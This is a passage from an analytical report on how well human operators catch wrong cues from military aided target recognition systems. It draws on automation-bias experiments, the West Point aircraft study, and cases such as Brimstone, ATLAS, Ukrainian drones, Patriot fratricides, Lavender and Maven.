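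The important uncued objects may also be rarer in combat than in a laboratory. People often miss a nuclear device that appears in one trial out of ten, even though it appears dozens of times in a two-and-a-half-hour experiment. A gunner might go weeks without seeing a friendly vehicle beside a cued enemy tank. People generally notice rare things less reliably, which suggests that the gunner would do worse. But the participants had nothing at stake, and a gunner who knows that friendly troops are close might look much harder for them.

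Differences between people and between scenes can hide the effect of a cue or make one appear where there is none. An experienced gunner without cues may outperform a novice who has them, and a tank in the open is easy to find either way. Testers therefore need comparable people and comparable scenes with and without the aid, as with the land mines in Illinois. They also need to include important objects that the recognizer will not cue. If every scored object has a box around it, the test can measure how much faster the gunner becomes, but not which uncued objects the gunner now misses.

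## When do operators accept a wrong cue or reject a right one?

Operators tend to accept false cues when most cues are right, and to reject correct cues when most are wrong. Both tendencies are partly sensible, because advice that is usually right deserves more weight. But they make the catch rate depend on how good the recognizer is, how common targets are and how long the operator has to look. The catch rate can therefore change a great deal even if the operator's skill doesn't.

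### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory quantifies a person's sensitivity and criterion. Suppose a gunner judges how much each boxed vehicle on a thermal image looks like a tank. On a scale of tank-likeness, tanks score higher on average than tractors, but blur and distance make the scores overlap. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which the gunner says "tank".

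If the tractors average 0 and the tanks average 2, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1, then d′ is 2. A gunner with a criterion of 1, halfway between the averages, accepts 84 percent of the tanks and rejects 84 percent of the tractors. With a criterion of 1.5, the gunner rejects 93 percent of the tractors but accepts only 69 percent of the tanks. Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To make fewer errors of both kinds, the gunner needs more sensitivity, which might come from a sharper image or a longer look.

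The best criterion depends on how often the cues are right. If r is the share of cues that are right, and a wrong engagement is C times as bad as rejecting a real tank, the criterion that does the least harm on average is

d′/2 + ln(C(1 − r)/r) / d′.

As r rises, the logarithm falls, so the gunner should demand less evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, 27 percent of the cues were right where tanks were rare and 82 percent where they were more common. The table shows how an ideal gunner would respond in both places if the two errors were equally bad (C = 1). It also includes a recognizer whose cues are right 99 percent of the time and a gunner with a poorer view (d′ = 1).

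| Share of cues that are right | False cues rejected, d′ = 2 | Tanks accepted, d′ = 2 | False cues rejected, d′ = 1 | Tanks accepted, d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 93% | 69% | 93% | 31% |
| 82% | 60% | 96% | 16% | 98% |
| 99% | 10% | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% |

With a good view, the same gunner using the same software rejects 93 percent of false cues at the first location and 60 percent at the second. The recognizer produces fewer false cues at the second location (40 instead of 49), but wrong engagements rise from about 3 to 16.

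A gunner who considered a wrong engagement ten times as bad as a rejected tank would catch 92 percent of the false cues at the second location, but would also reject 27 percent of the real tanks. The catch rate therefore depends partly on how the gunner weighs the two errors, so two equally skilled gunners could have very different catch rates.

Operators don't do this calculation in a turret, and people usually shift their criterion less than the ideal, as soldiers did when they searched a virtual environment for hostile people. Still, the model shows that a careful operator can accept a false cue. Operators make an error when they give the cue too much weight, or when they hardly look at the vehicle because the software has already labeled it.

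### When false cues are rare

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Complacency is a closely related problem in which people check a machine less than they should because it has been working well.

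The classic experiment on complacency is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants flew a simple simulator, managed its fuel and watched an automatic system that was supposed to correct engine faults. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. People apparently checked the system less when its performance seemed predictable.

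A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators might therefore scrutinize a recognizer less if it performs steadily in training than if it is erratic, and they might be especially likely to accept its first false cue in combat.

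The kind of advice also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people match friendly units with enemy targets. Some versions of the software only organized the relevant information, while others recommended a decision. The software was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Correct advice made people faster. At 80 percent reliability, the software's mistakes reduced people's accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only organized information. At 60 percent, mistakes by both kinds of software reduced accuracy.

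This suggests that a box reading "possible vehicle, tracked" is safer than one reading "enemy tank, engage", because the first leaves more of the judgment to the gunner. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues is consistent with this. According to Johnson's (2025) summary of its main result, more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. Onnasch and colleagues found that these problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. Aided target recognition is close to that boundary, since a confident label on a target is almost a recommendation to shoot.

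The meta-analysis covered many kinds of system, and most participants in such experiments were not soldiers deciding whether to kill someone. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size in a tank or a drone control room is unknown.

### When false cues are common

If most cues are wrong, operators start to ignore them. They then reject wrong cues at a high rate, but they also respond more slowly to correct cues or are likely to reject them. In the extreme case, they turn the recognizer off, which Ratches feared would happen in ground combat.

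Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an automated aid gives an alert, from reliance, which is relaxing when it gives none. In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009), participants received an aid's recommendation about each image in a series, then decided whether the image contained an enemy target, much as a drone operator might. The experiment varied how often the aid was wrong and whether its errors were false alarms or misses. The results fitted a model in which false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance.

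Lowering the recognizer's threshold to detect more tanks gives the operator more reason to doubt each box, which helps them reject false cues, but less reason to search where there is no box. Raising the threshold does the opposite. The rate at which operators reject false cues, measured at one threshold, may therefore not hold at another, even if the false cues look much the same.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined 35 results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation, such as alarms. They found that people performed worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70 percent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which deals with warnings of other aircraft, puts the threshold at about 75 percent and notes that people may continue to depend on an aid less reliable than that.

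The 70 percent figure is easy to misapply to target recognition because it refers to the share of all the aid's judgments that are right, including those where it correctly gives no cue. The recognizer in the earlier example correctly handled 949 of 1,000 vehicles, so it was almost 95 percent reliable, well above the threshold. But because tanks were rare, only 27 percent of its cues were right, and an operator who sees only the cues might reasonably consider it a nuisance. A reported reliability of 95 percent therefore doesn't show that operators will take the cues seriously.

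People can also underuse an accurate aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid whose d′ was 3, which gave a yes-or-no judgment and a confidence estimate. With a neutral criterion, such an aid would be right about 93 percent of the time, and a person with a d′ of 2 would be right 84 percent of the time. Together they could reach about 96 percent if their errors were independent and the team weighed the evidence from each perfectly. The teams of person and aid did much worse than they could have. Their efficiency was close to that of the least efficient models in the comparison and substantially lower than that of pairs of people working together.

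People can give too little weight to a good aid in one setting and too much to a poor one in another. When the software recommends an attack, underuse is the less worrying error for safety because operators still rely on their own judgment. But underuse also loses much of the benefit that was supposed to justify the recognizer, and commanders may respond by pressing operators to trust it more.

### How rarity changes detection

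The best evidence that people adjust their criterion to what they usually see comes from unaided searches. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

In *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) ran a simulated baggage check in which 98 percent of the bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, claiming to see targets that were not there. In a second experiment, the share of bags with targets rose and fell over 1,000 trials. People's criterion changed with it, but their sensitivity did not.

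An operator who checks cues is in a similar position, except that what matters is the share of cues that are right. The baggage experiments suggest that someone who has confirmed tanks in 98 of 100 boxes will become more willing to say "tank", even though they can still recognize tanks as well as before. Eye tests and recognition training would not reveal the problem, because they measure sensitivity.

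Volunteers in an experiment often find out whether they were right, so they can adjust their expectations to match the recognizer's actual performance. A gunner in combat who destroys a farm truck at three kilometers may never learn what it was, and might count the cue as correct. The gunner's confidence in the recognizer would then grow even as its performance got worse.

A briefing can also create expectations. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian military research, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether to engage the soldiers they met. They completed four blocks of 12 encounters, and before some blocks their instructions described a general threat. The reservists then reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at recognizing real ones. They also mistook friendly or neutral soldiers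 for enemies somewhat more often, though this effect was only marginally significant.

This pattern is what a lower criterion would produce. The reservists had no recognizer, so the briefing alone seems to have made them more ready to see an enemy. A gunner who hears that tanks are coming and then sees a box labeled "tank" has two reasons to expect one apart from what he sees in the picture.

Another Canadian experiment in the summary made the differences between friend and enemy less dependable. Participants shot more friendly soldiers when those soldiers might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with the enemy. When the enemy's features were uncertain, participants hit fewer enemies but did not shoot more friendly soldiers. A catch rate measured with one set of uniforms and vehicles may therefore not hold in a war where both sides use the same uniforms and vehicles.

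### Time pressure and workload

A shorter look reduces the gunner's sensitivity (d′) because there is less time to compare details. As the table shows, the effect on the catch rate depends on how many of the cues are right. When 82 percent are right, halving d′ from 2 to 1 cuts the ideal gunner's catch rate from 60 to 16 percent. When only 27 percent are right, the same halving leaves the catch rate at 93 percent, but the gunner then rejects most of the real tanks. In both cases the gunner relies more on expectations because the picture is less informative.

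This is the ideal response to a poor view, so training cannot entirely remove it. Removing it completely requires giving the operator more time or a better picture, or accepting that many real targets will be missed.

Having other tasks to do affects operators much as a deadline does. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, people missed many of the automatic system's failures when they also had to fly and manage fuel, but did much better when watching the system was their only task. Wickens and Dixon likewise found that an aid's reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high. People seemed to depend on the aid to keep up with their other tasks, so their performance suffered more when it was wrong.

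A catch rate measured with a rested operator who only judges boxes is therefore probably too high for a vehicle commander who is also talking on the radio and watching for mines. The measured rate is also least dependable for operators with too much to look at, and armies buy recognizers partly to help those operators.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants learned to check the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

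In each real round, participants gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could keep their answer or change it. They were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so recommendations were right only about half the time, however the adviser was described.

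People's background in AI affected how often they changed their answer after advice from the algorithm. The predicted rate was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate what they know. The differences are statistically significant but modest, and changing an answer is not always a mistake.

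Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent of the time for people with a perfect score. People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch from their first answer to the AI's in the harder rounds. Those rounds both allowed less time and hid a feature completely, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of a worse picture.

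Participants got an average of 53 percent of the practice rounds right, and guessing would give 50. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment therefore shows more about how people treat advice on a task they can barely do than about how a trained gunner would treat a cue.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covered AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it:

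| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, all AI-advised trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, after wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a right answer, all AI-advised trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The result is encouraging, but the cadets switched to a wrong answer only 20 times in total. They also took the survey three years later than the public sample, after AI chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of those who received the invitation completed it.

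The 8.3 percent excludes cadets who had already misidentified the aircraft before receiving the same wrong advice, because they had no correct answer to switch from. With a weapon, their errors would still be wrong engagements, so the figure does not mean that cadets caught almost 92 percent of wrong cues. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were in the practice rounds, about 69 percent would still have been right after wrong advice. The same calculation gives only about 34 percent for the public. These estimates are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft, but they are closer to what a weapons program needs to know.

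The last row of the table gives a figure of 45 percent for what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from software. Since the advice was right in about half the trials, that would mean people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The study probably counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, so the figure includes many who had already given the right answer. It is weak evidence of how often operators would reject a correct cue.

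The experiment also differs from aided target recognition in that participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A gunner normally sees the box first and may never form an independent opinion, so the experiment could easily understate how often operators accept false cues.

Cadets changed their answer in 6.5 percent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague who seems competent.

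Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with sergeants, other services and officers later in their careers. For now, the cadets' results are evidence that some military users can resist wrong advice fairly well when they are judging still pictures and are not under fire.

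### What helps operators judge cues

Telling operators how reliable the aid is can help. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested this with a simulated version of a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. In the real device, a unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person might be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

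Suppose half of 100 people are enemies and half are friends, and ten of the friends have broken transponders. Of the 60 people who don't reply, 83 percent are enemies. If 25 of the friends have broken transponders, 75 people don't reply, and only 67 percent of them are enemies. A soldier who knows this should demand more evidence before shooting in the second case. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used the same kind of formula as above to calculate the ideal criterion for each condition of their experiment, and compared it with the criterion participants used. The difference shows whether people rely on the device too much or too little.

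According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability for themselves. They relied on it more when they trusted it, but their trust did not closely match its true accuracy. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. In a later experiment in the same program, the display showed the reliability. A symbol that faded as reliability fell improved participants' sensitivity, and combining the reliability with the identification in one symbol led to more appropriate reliance than showing them separately.

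That last result complicates the US Army researchers' suggestion, described earlier, to display confidence separately from the box. The two displays served different purposes, so neither result settles which format to use, and a developer would need to test both with the actual recognizer.

Telling operators how reliable the system is helps only if the figure is correct for the area they are in. A gunner who hears "ninety-five percent reliable" would be misled in an area where 73 percent of the cues are wrong. The gunner needs to know what share of cues is correct in that area, which may be unknown in a war.

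In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, although the advice was equally good in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of good calibration, and paying attention to test results is usually sensible. But if a program exaggerates how well it has tested a recognizer, well-trained officers may be the people it misleads most.

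Practice with failures affects checking more directly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced occasional wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The training did not eliminate complacency, but the researchers considered it a way to reduce the risk.

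For a gunner, the equivalent would be training that includes realistic false cues, such as a box around a tractor with a raised loader. The proportion of false cues would need some care, because gunners could learn to reject correct cues if half were wrong, and would learn to stop checking the cues if nearly all were right.

Accountability sometimes reduces errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no such benefit from telling professional pilots they would be accountable, but pilots who said they already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more. A rule holding the gunner responsible for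 every shot may therefore add little, especially since most gunners presumably feel responsible already.

Explanations from the software do not always help operators judge its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

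These remedies act on the individual operator, but the organization can undo them. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such a procedure would accept false cues even without any bias. A commander who judges crews by how quickly they respond to cues could have the same effect without a written procedure.

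### Why one catch rate is not enough

A program that relies on the operator's check usually wants one number to put into the calculation of wrong engagements. The ideal gunner in the first table shows how misleading that could be. Suppose, as before, that the program will tolerate one wrong engagement per 10,000 non-targets and tests the recognizer until it has enough trials without a false cue:

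| Conditions | Catch rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27% of cues right, good view | 93% | 2,000 |
| 82% of cues right, good view | 60% | 12,000 |
| 82% of cues right, poor view | 16% | 25,000 |
| 99% of cues right, good view | 10% | 27,000 |

A program that measured the catch rate in the first set of conditions and stopped after 2,000 trials would have done only a sixth of the testing that the second set requires. In the last row, the operator's check reduces the 30,000 trials that a fully automatic weapon would need by only a tenth. The gunner has little reason to question the cues in that row because they are the best in the table.

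Real operators will probably vary less than this. They tend to adjust their criterion too little, and most would surely consider killing a farmer worse than letting a tank escape. A gunner who considered it ten times as bad would catch 44 percent of the false cues in the last row and 92 percent of those in the second. But that weighting may also change, since a crew that has just lost a vehicle to an enemy tank may start to worry more about the tanks it fails to shoot.

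A program could use the lowest catch rate across the conditions it expects, including the busiest operator and the longest run of correct cues. It should also record how many real targets operators rejected in each condition, because an operator who rejects every cue has a catch rate of 100 percent. Judged by that rate alone, a recognizer that operators never use could appear safe.

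## What has happened when such systems entered service?

No armed force seems to have published how often its operators catch wrong cues in combat. Researchers can measure this in an experiment because they decide how many cues are wrong, but nobody keeps such a count in a war. The record consists of accident inquiries, manufacturers' descriptions and press reports, and it is weighted toward cases that went badly. It still shows why designers kept an operator and what information operators had when they approved something they should have rejected.

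The best-documented systems do quite different jobs:

| System | What the software works on | What it produces | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone missile | Radar returns from vehicles | A target to steer toward | Which vehicle to mark with a laser, or where to send the missile |
| ATLAS gun sight | Camera images | Cues, with the gun already aimed | Whether to fire |
| Ukrainian attack drones | Video | Steering toward a selected object | Which object to attack |
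| Patriot air defense | Radar tracks | A class, such as "aircraft" or "missile" | Whether to fire or, in automatic mode, whether to stop the system |
| Lavender (as reported) | Records about people | A score for likely membership of an armed group | Whether to approve the person as a target |
| Maven | Satellite images, signals, reports | Target lists and suggested attacks | Which targets to strike |

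Brimstone, ATLAS and the drones recognize or follow objects in sensor data. Patriot, Lavender and Maven provide weaker evidence about recognizers, but more is publicly known about how people approved their recommendations.

### Why Brimstone gained a laser

Brimstone is a British missile for attacking vehicles, designed with Cold War tank formations in mind. A radar in its nose searched the ground for a suitable vehicle and guided the missile to it without anyone checking the choice.

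The missile reached the Royal Air Force (RAF) in March 2005, about four years late according to CSIS's missile database. By then British crews were fighting insurgents who moved among civilians. On the missile's radar, a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents, according to Defense Media Network. New rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, so crews could not use the missile.

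More testing would not have solved this. A longer trial cannot help the radar tell a bus from a truck if both return nearly the same signal. The picture from the aircraft's camera contained the missing information, and a person had to supply it.

The RAF urgently requested a second seeker that follows a laser, in 2007 according to CSIS or in May 2008 according to Army Technology. Crews first used the missile in operations in 2009, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground keeps a laser on the chosen vehicle, and the missile steers toward the reflected light. In principle, that person can move the laser away during the flight if a civilian comes into view.

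In this mode the software gives the operator no suggestion to accept or reject, so a wrong engagement would normally come from the operator's own mistake about the vehicle. Far less has to be proved about the recognizer than in aided recognition, because it no longer selects anything. However, a person has to find the target unaided.

Brimstone still has its automatic mode. MBDA's *Brimstone Data Sheet* (2017) describes the operator's role as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" and lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once as another option. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists the same choice, along with a mode that combines laser and radar against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. A crew that selects radar alone relies on the recognizer again, and so needs all the evidence that the laser made unnecessary. There seem to be no public figures on how often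 the radar picks the wrong vehicle or how often crews have used each mode in combat.

### The gun sight that the Army renamed

In early 2019 the US Army asked companies and universities for ideas for the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS. The Army wanted ground vehicles to find, identify and attack targets at least three times as fast as crews could by hand. The news site Quartz reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines.

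The Army then rewrote the request. Tucker (2019), in *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy*, reported that officials were also drafting talking points stressing that the program would follow Pentagon policy on human control. Futurism quotes the added paragraph, under which all autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "remain subject to the guidelines" in Directive 3000.09. The directive does not require that a human always make the decision to use lethal force, although Futurism read it that way, so the new paragraph did not by itself rule out an automatic version.

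Breaking Defense (2019) described the US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System as software that would find threats the crew had missed, rank them and aim the gun, but would be physically unable to fire. By October 2020 the Army had changed "Automated" in the name to "Aided".

General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described the sequence to The National Interest in *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*. The algorithm decides whether an object is a target, turns the weapon toward it, and sets the aim and the ammunition. The gunner still has to judge the object and pull the trigger. If the gunner sees the object only through the sensor that feeds the software, this is the single-image design that does not fit the safety standard well.

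Murray also said that soldiers who could identify close to 70 percent of threats on flashcards often became gunners, and that the software identified as many as 98 percent. That comparison leaves out the base rate, which is how common threats are among the objects the software examines. If only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, software that correctly classifies 98 percent of the tanks and 98 percent of the other vehicles would produce as many false cues as correct ones. A flashcard test also has no rocks, sheds or half-hidden tractors unless its designers include them.

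When the Army tried a virtual prototype on soldiers, it found a flaw that no test of the recognizer alone would have revealed. The system sent the soldier a picture of each possible target. When soldiers selected a picture, the sight swung to that object, and they lost track of where they had been searching. Each cue, right or wrong, therefore interrupted the search for targets that the software had missed. John Graybeal, an engineering psychologist at the Army laboratory that ran the test, said that the developers responded with a way to return the sight to its previous position.

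On October 28, 2020, the Army showed ATLAS to reporters at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. According to *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020), the aim was to let a crew engage three targets in the time it normally takes to engage one. If a crew now needs 30 seconds per target, it would have 10. Whether that is dangerous depends on where the 20 seconds come from. Turning the turret faster leaves the gunner as much time to look at the object, but shortening that look makes false cues harder to catch. The Army's description does not break down the time saved.

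There seems to be no public announcement that the Army has fielded ATLAS, and no published trial data on how many false cues its gunners accepted.

### Drones that follow a target the pilot has chosen

A pilot in Ukraine flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link often fails near the target because it is jammed or the drone has dropped behind trees or a building. Terminal guidance is meant to get the drone through those last few hundred meters. The pilot marks an object, and the software finds it in each new video frame and steers the drone to it, even if the link is gone.

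Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Auterion, a drone software company, said in July 2025 that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. By 2026, according to CSIS, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance were routine on Ukrainian drones, and drones of all kinds flew about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

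The simplest kind of guidance follows a patch of pixels without recognizing what it shows, so it can follow a tractor as well as a tank. The pilot is responsible for identifying the object, and the software's typical error is to lose the patch and continue toward something else nearby. More advanced kits also classify objects, so they can suggest targets or find the chosen one again after losing it. These kits can make a recognition error after the pilot has lost the video feed.

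A pilot choosing a target from 400 meters away may be able to detect a tank but not recognize it as one. Suppose the drone's camera spreads 720 pixels across a 90-degree view. At 400 meters the scene is 800 meters wide, and a tank 2.2 meters tall is about two pixels high. That is just enough to detect it by Johnson's rule of thumb, which requires one pair of lines across the target for detection and at least two pixels for each pair. Recognizing it as a tank would take eight pixels, which the camera would provide at about 100 meters, and identifying its type would take 16, at about 50 meters. A drone flying at 20 meters a second covers the distance from 400 to 100 meters in 15 seconds.

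A pilot who locks on at 400 meters because of jamming may therefore have to commit before the camera can show what the object is. If the link holds, the pilot can keep watching and turn the drone away. Pilots rarely depend on the camera's picture alone, since another drone has often watched the target for some time and a commander approves the strike. When the pilot locks on early, the other drone's view matters more than the pilot's own.

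US policy would call such a drone semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. But the operator selects the target before the software starts its work, so the human decision does not protect against later software errors. Testing has to establish how often the guidance moves to a different object, regardless of the pilot's skill.

CSIS is not quite consistent about how far Russia has gone beyond this. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Neither side publishes how often guided drones hit the wrong object, and a drone that destroys its camera on impact leaves little evidence unless another drone is filming.

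### Patriot crews and the aircraft that looked like missiles

The clearest official findings about a wrong classification come from air defense. Patriot is an American system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles. Its operators see symbols on a screen, with data such as speed, height and course, but no picture of the object.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, published in 2004, found that the classification criteria were very broad because they had to cover many types of missile from around the world.

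The crew had about one minute to decide. Their main check was an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and no valid answer came. The inquiry judged that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of the codes it should have had, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it was harder for the crew to ask anyone else about the track. The missing answer supported both the machine's classification and the crew's decision to accept it.

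The inquiry also reported that the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced against generic threats but had not practiced spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, so holding fire was not the safe default for them that it is for a gunner looking at a tractor.

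Ten days later, on April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command concluded that Patriot operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a more detailed account in *Army of None* (2018). He writes that crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so by Scharre's account that order led it to fire without anyone deciding to take the shot.

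The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

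John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, was less confident that more operator control would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traced the accidents to two decisions made long before 2003. Developers had automated whatever they could, without working out what job that left for the crew. The Army had then trained crews mostly through routine drills, which do not produce the expertise to recognize when the system is wrong. People are also bad at monitoring a system that almost never requires them to act. If Hawley is right, having a person decide whether to fire adds little protection until the army has spent years developing that person's judgment.

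Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. This figure is of little use for estimating the catch rate, because no public inquiry seems to give the number of false tracks that crews correctly left alone.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The main facts about the Lavender system, by contrast, are in dispute. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system used information such as phone records, contacts and membership of chat groups to score nearly every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

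The officers said that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90 percent had been marked correctly. Roughly two weeks into the war, it approved using the list without requiring an investigation of each person. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles.

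At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10 percent of the marks were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. A check on sex would find only the women among them. Assuming, for illustration, that one in ten of them was a woman, the officers would catch 10 percent of the errors and miss the other 3,330. The army did not attack everyone on the list. But according to the officers, the system sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people who had been given a militant's old phone, and a check on sex could not find these kinds of error.

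The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released the system, the sample or its approval records. The rules could also require independent examination while, in practice, staff spent 20 seconds on each target.

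Even if the officers' account is accurate, Lavender is a weak guide to aided target recognition. A gunner who looks longer at a tractor the software has marked may recognize it by its loader and large rear wheels. Membership in an armed group isn't visible, so an officer couldn't check it by looking longer at a man's picture and would have to reexamine the intelligence behind his score. Lavender is better evidence of how an organization can cut down a human check until it is fast enough to keep up with the software, while a person still approves every attack.

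### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System began in 2017 as an effort to recognize objects in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system now combines radar, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, lists and ranks targets, and suggests which unit should attack with which weapon. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

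Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the two teams handled similar numbers of targets, each person on the smaller team was responsible for 100 times as many, and far fewer people were in a position to notice that something was wrong.

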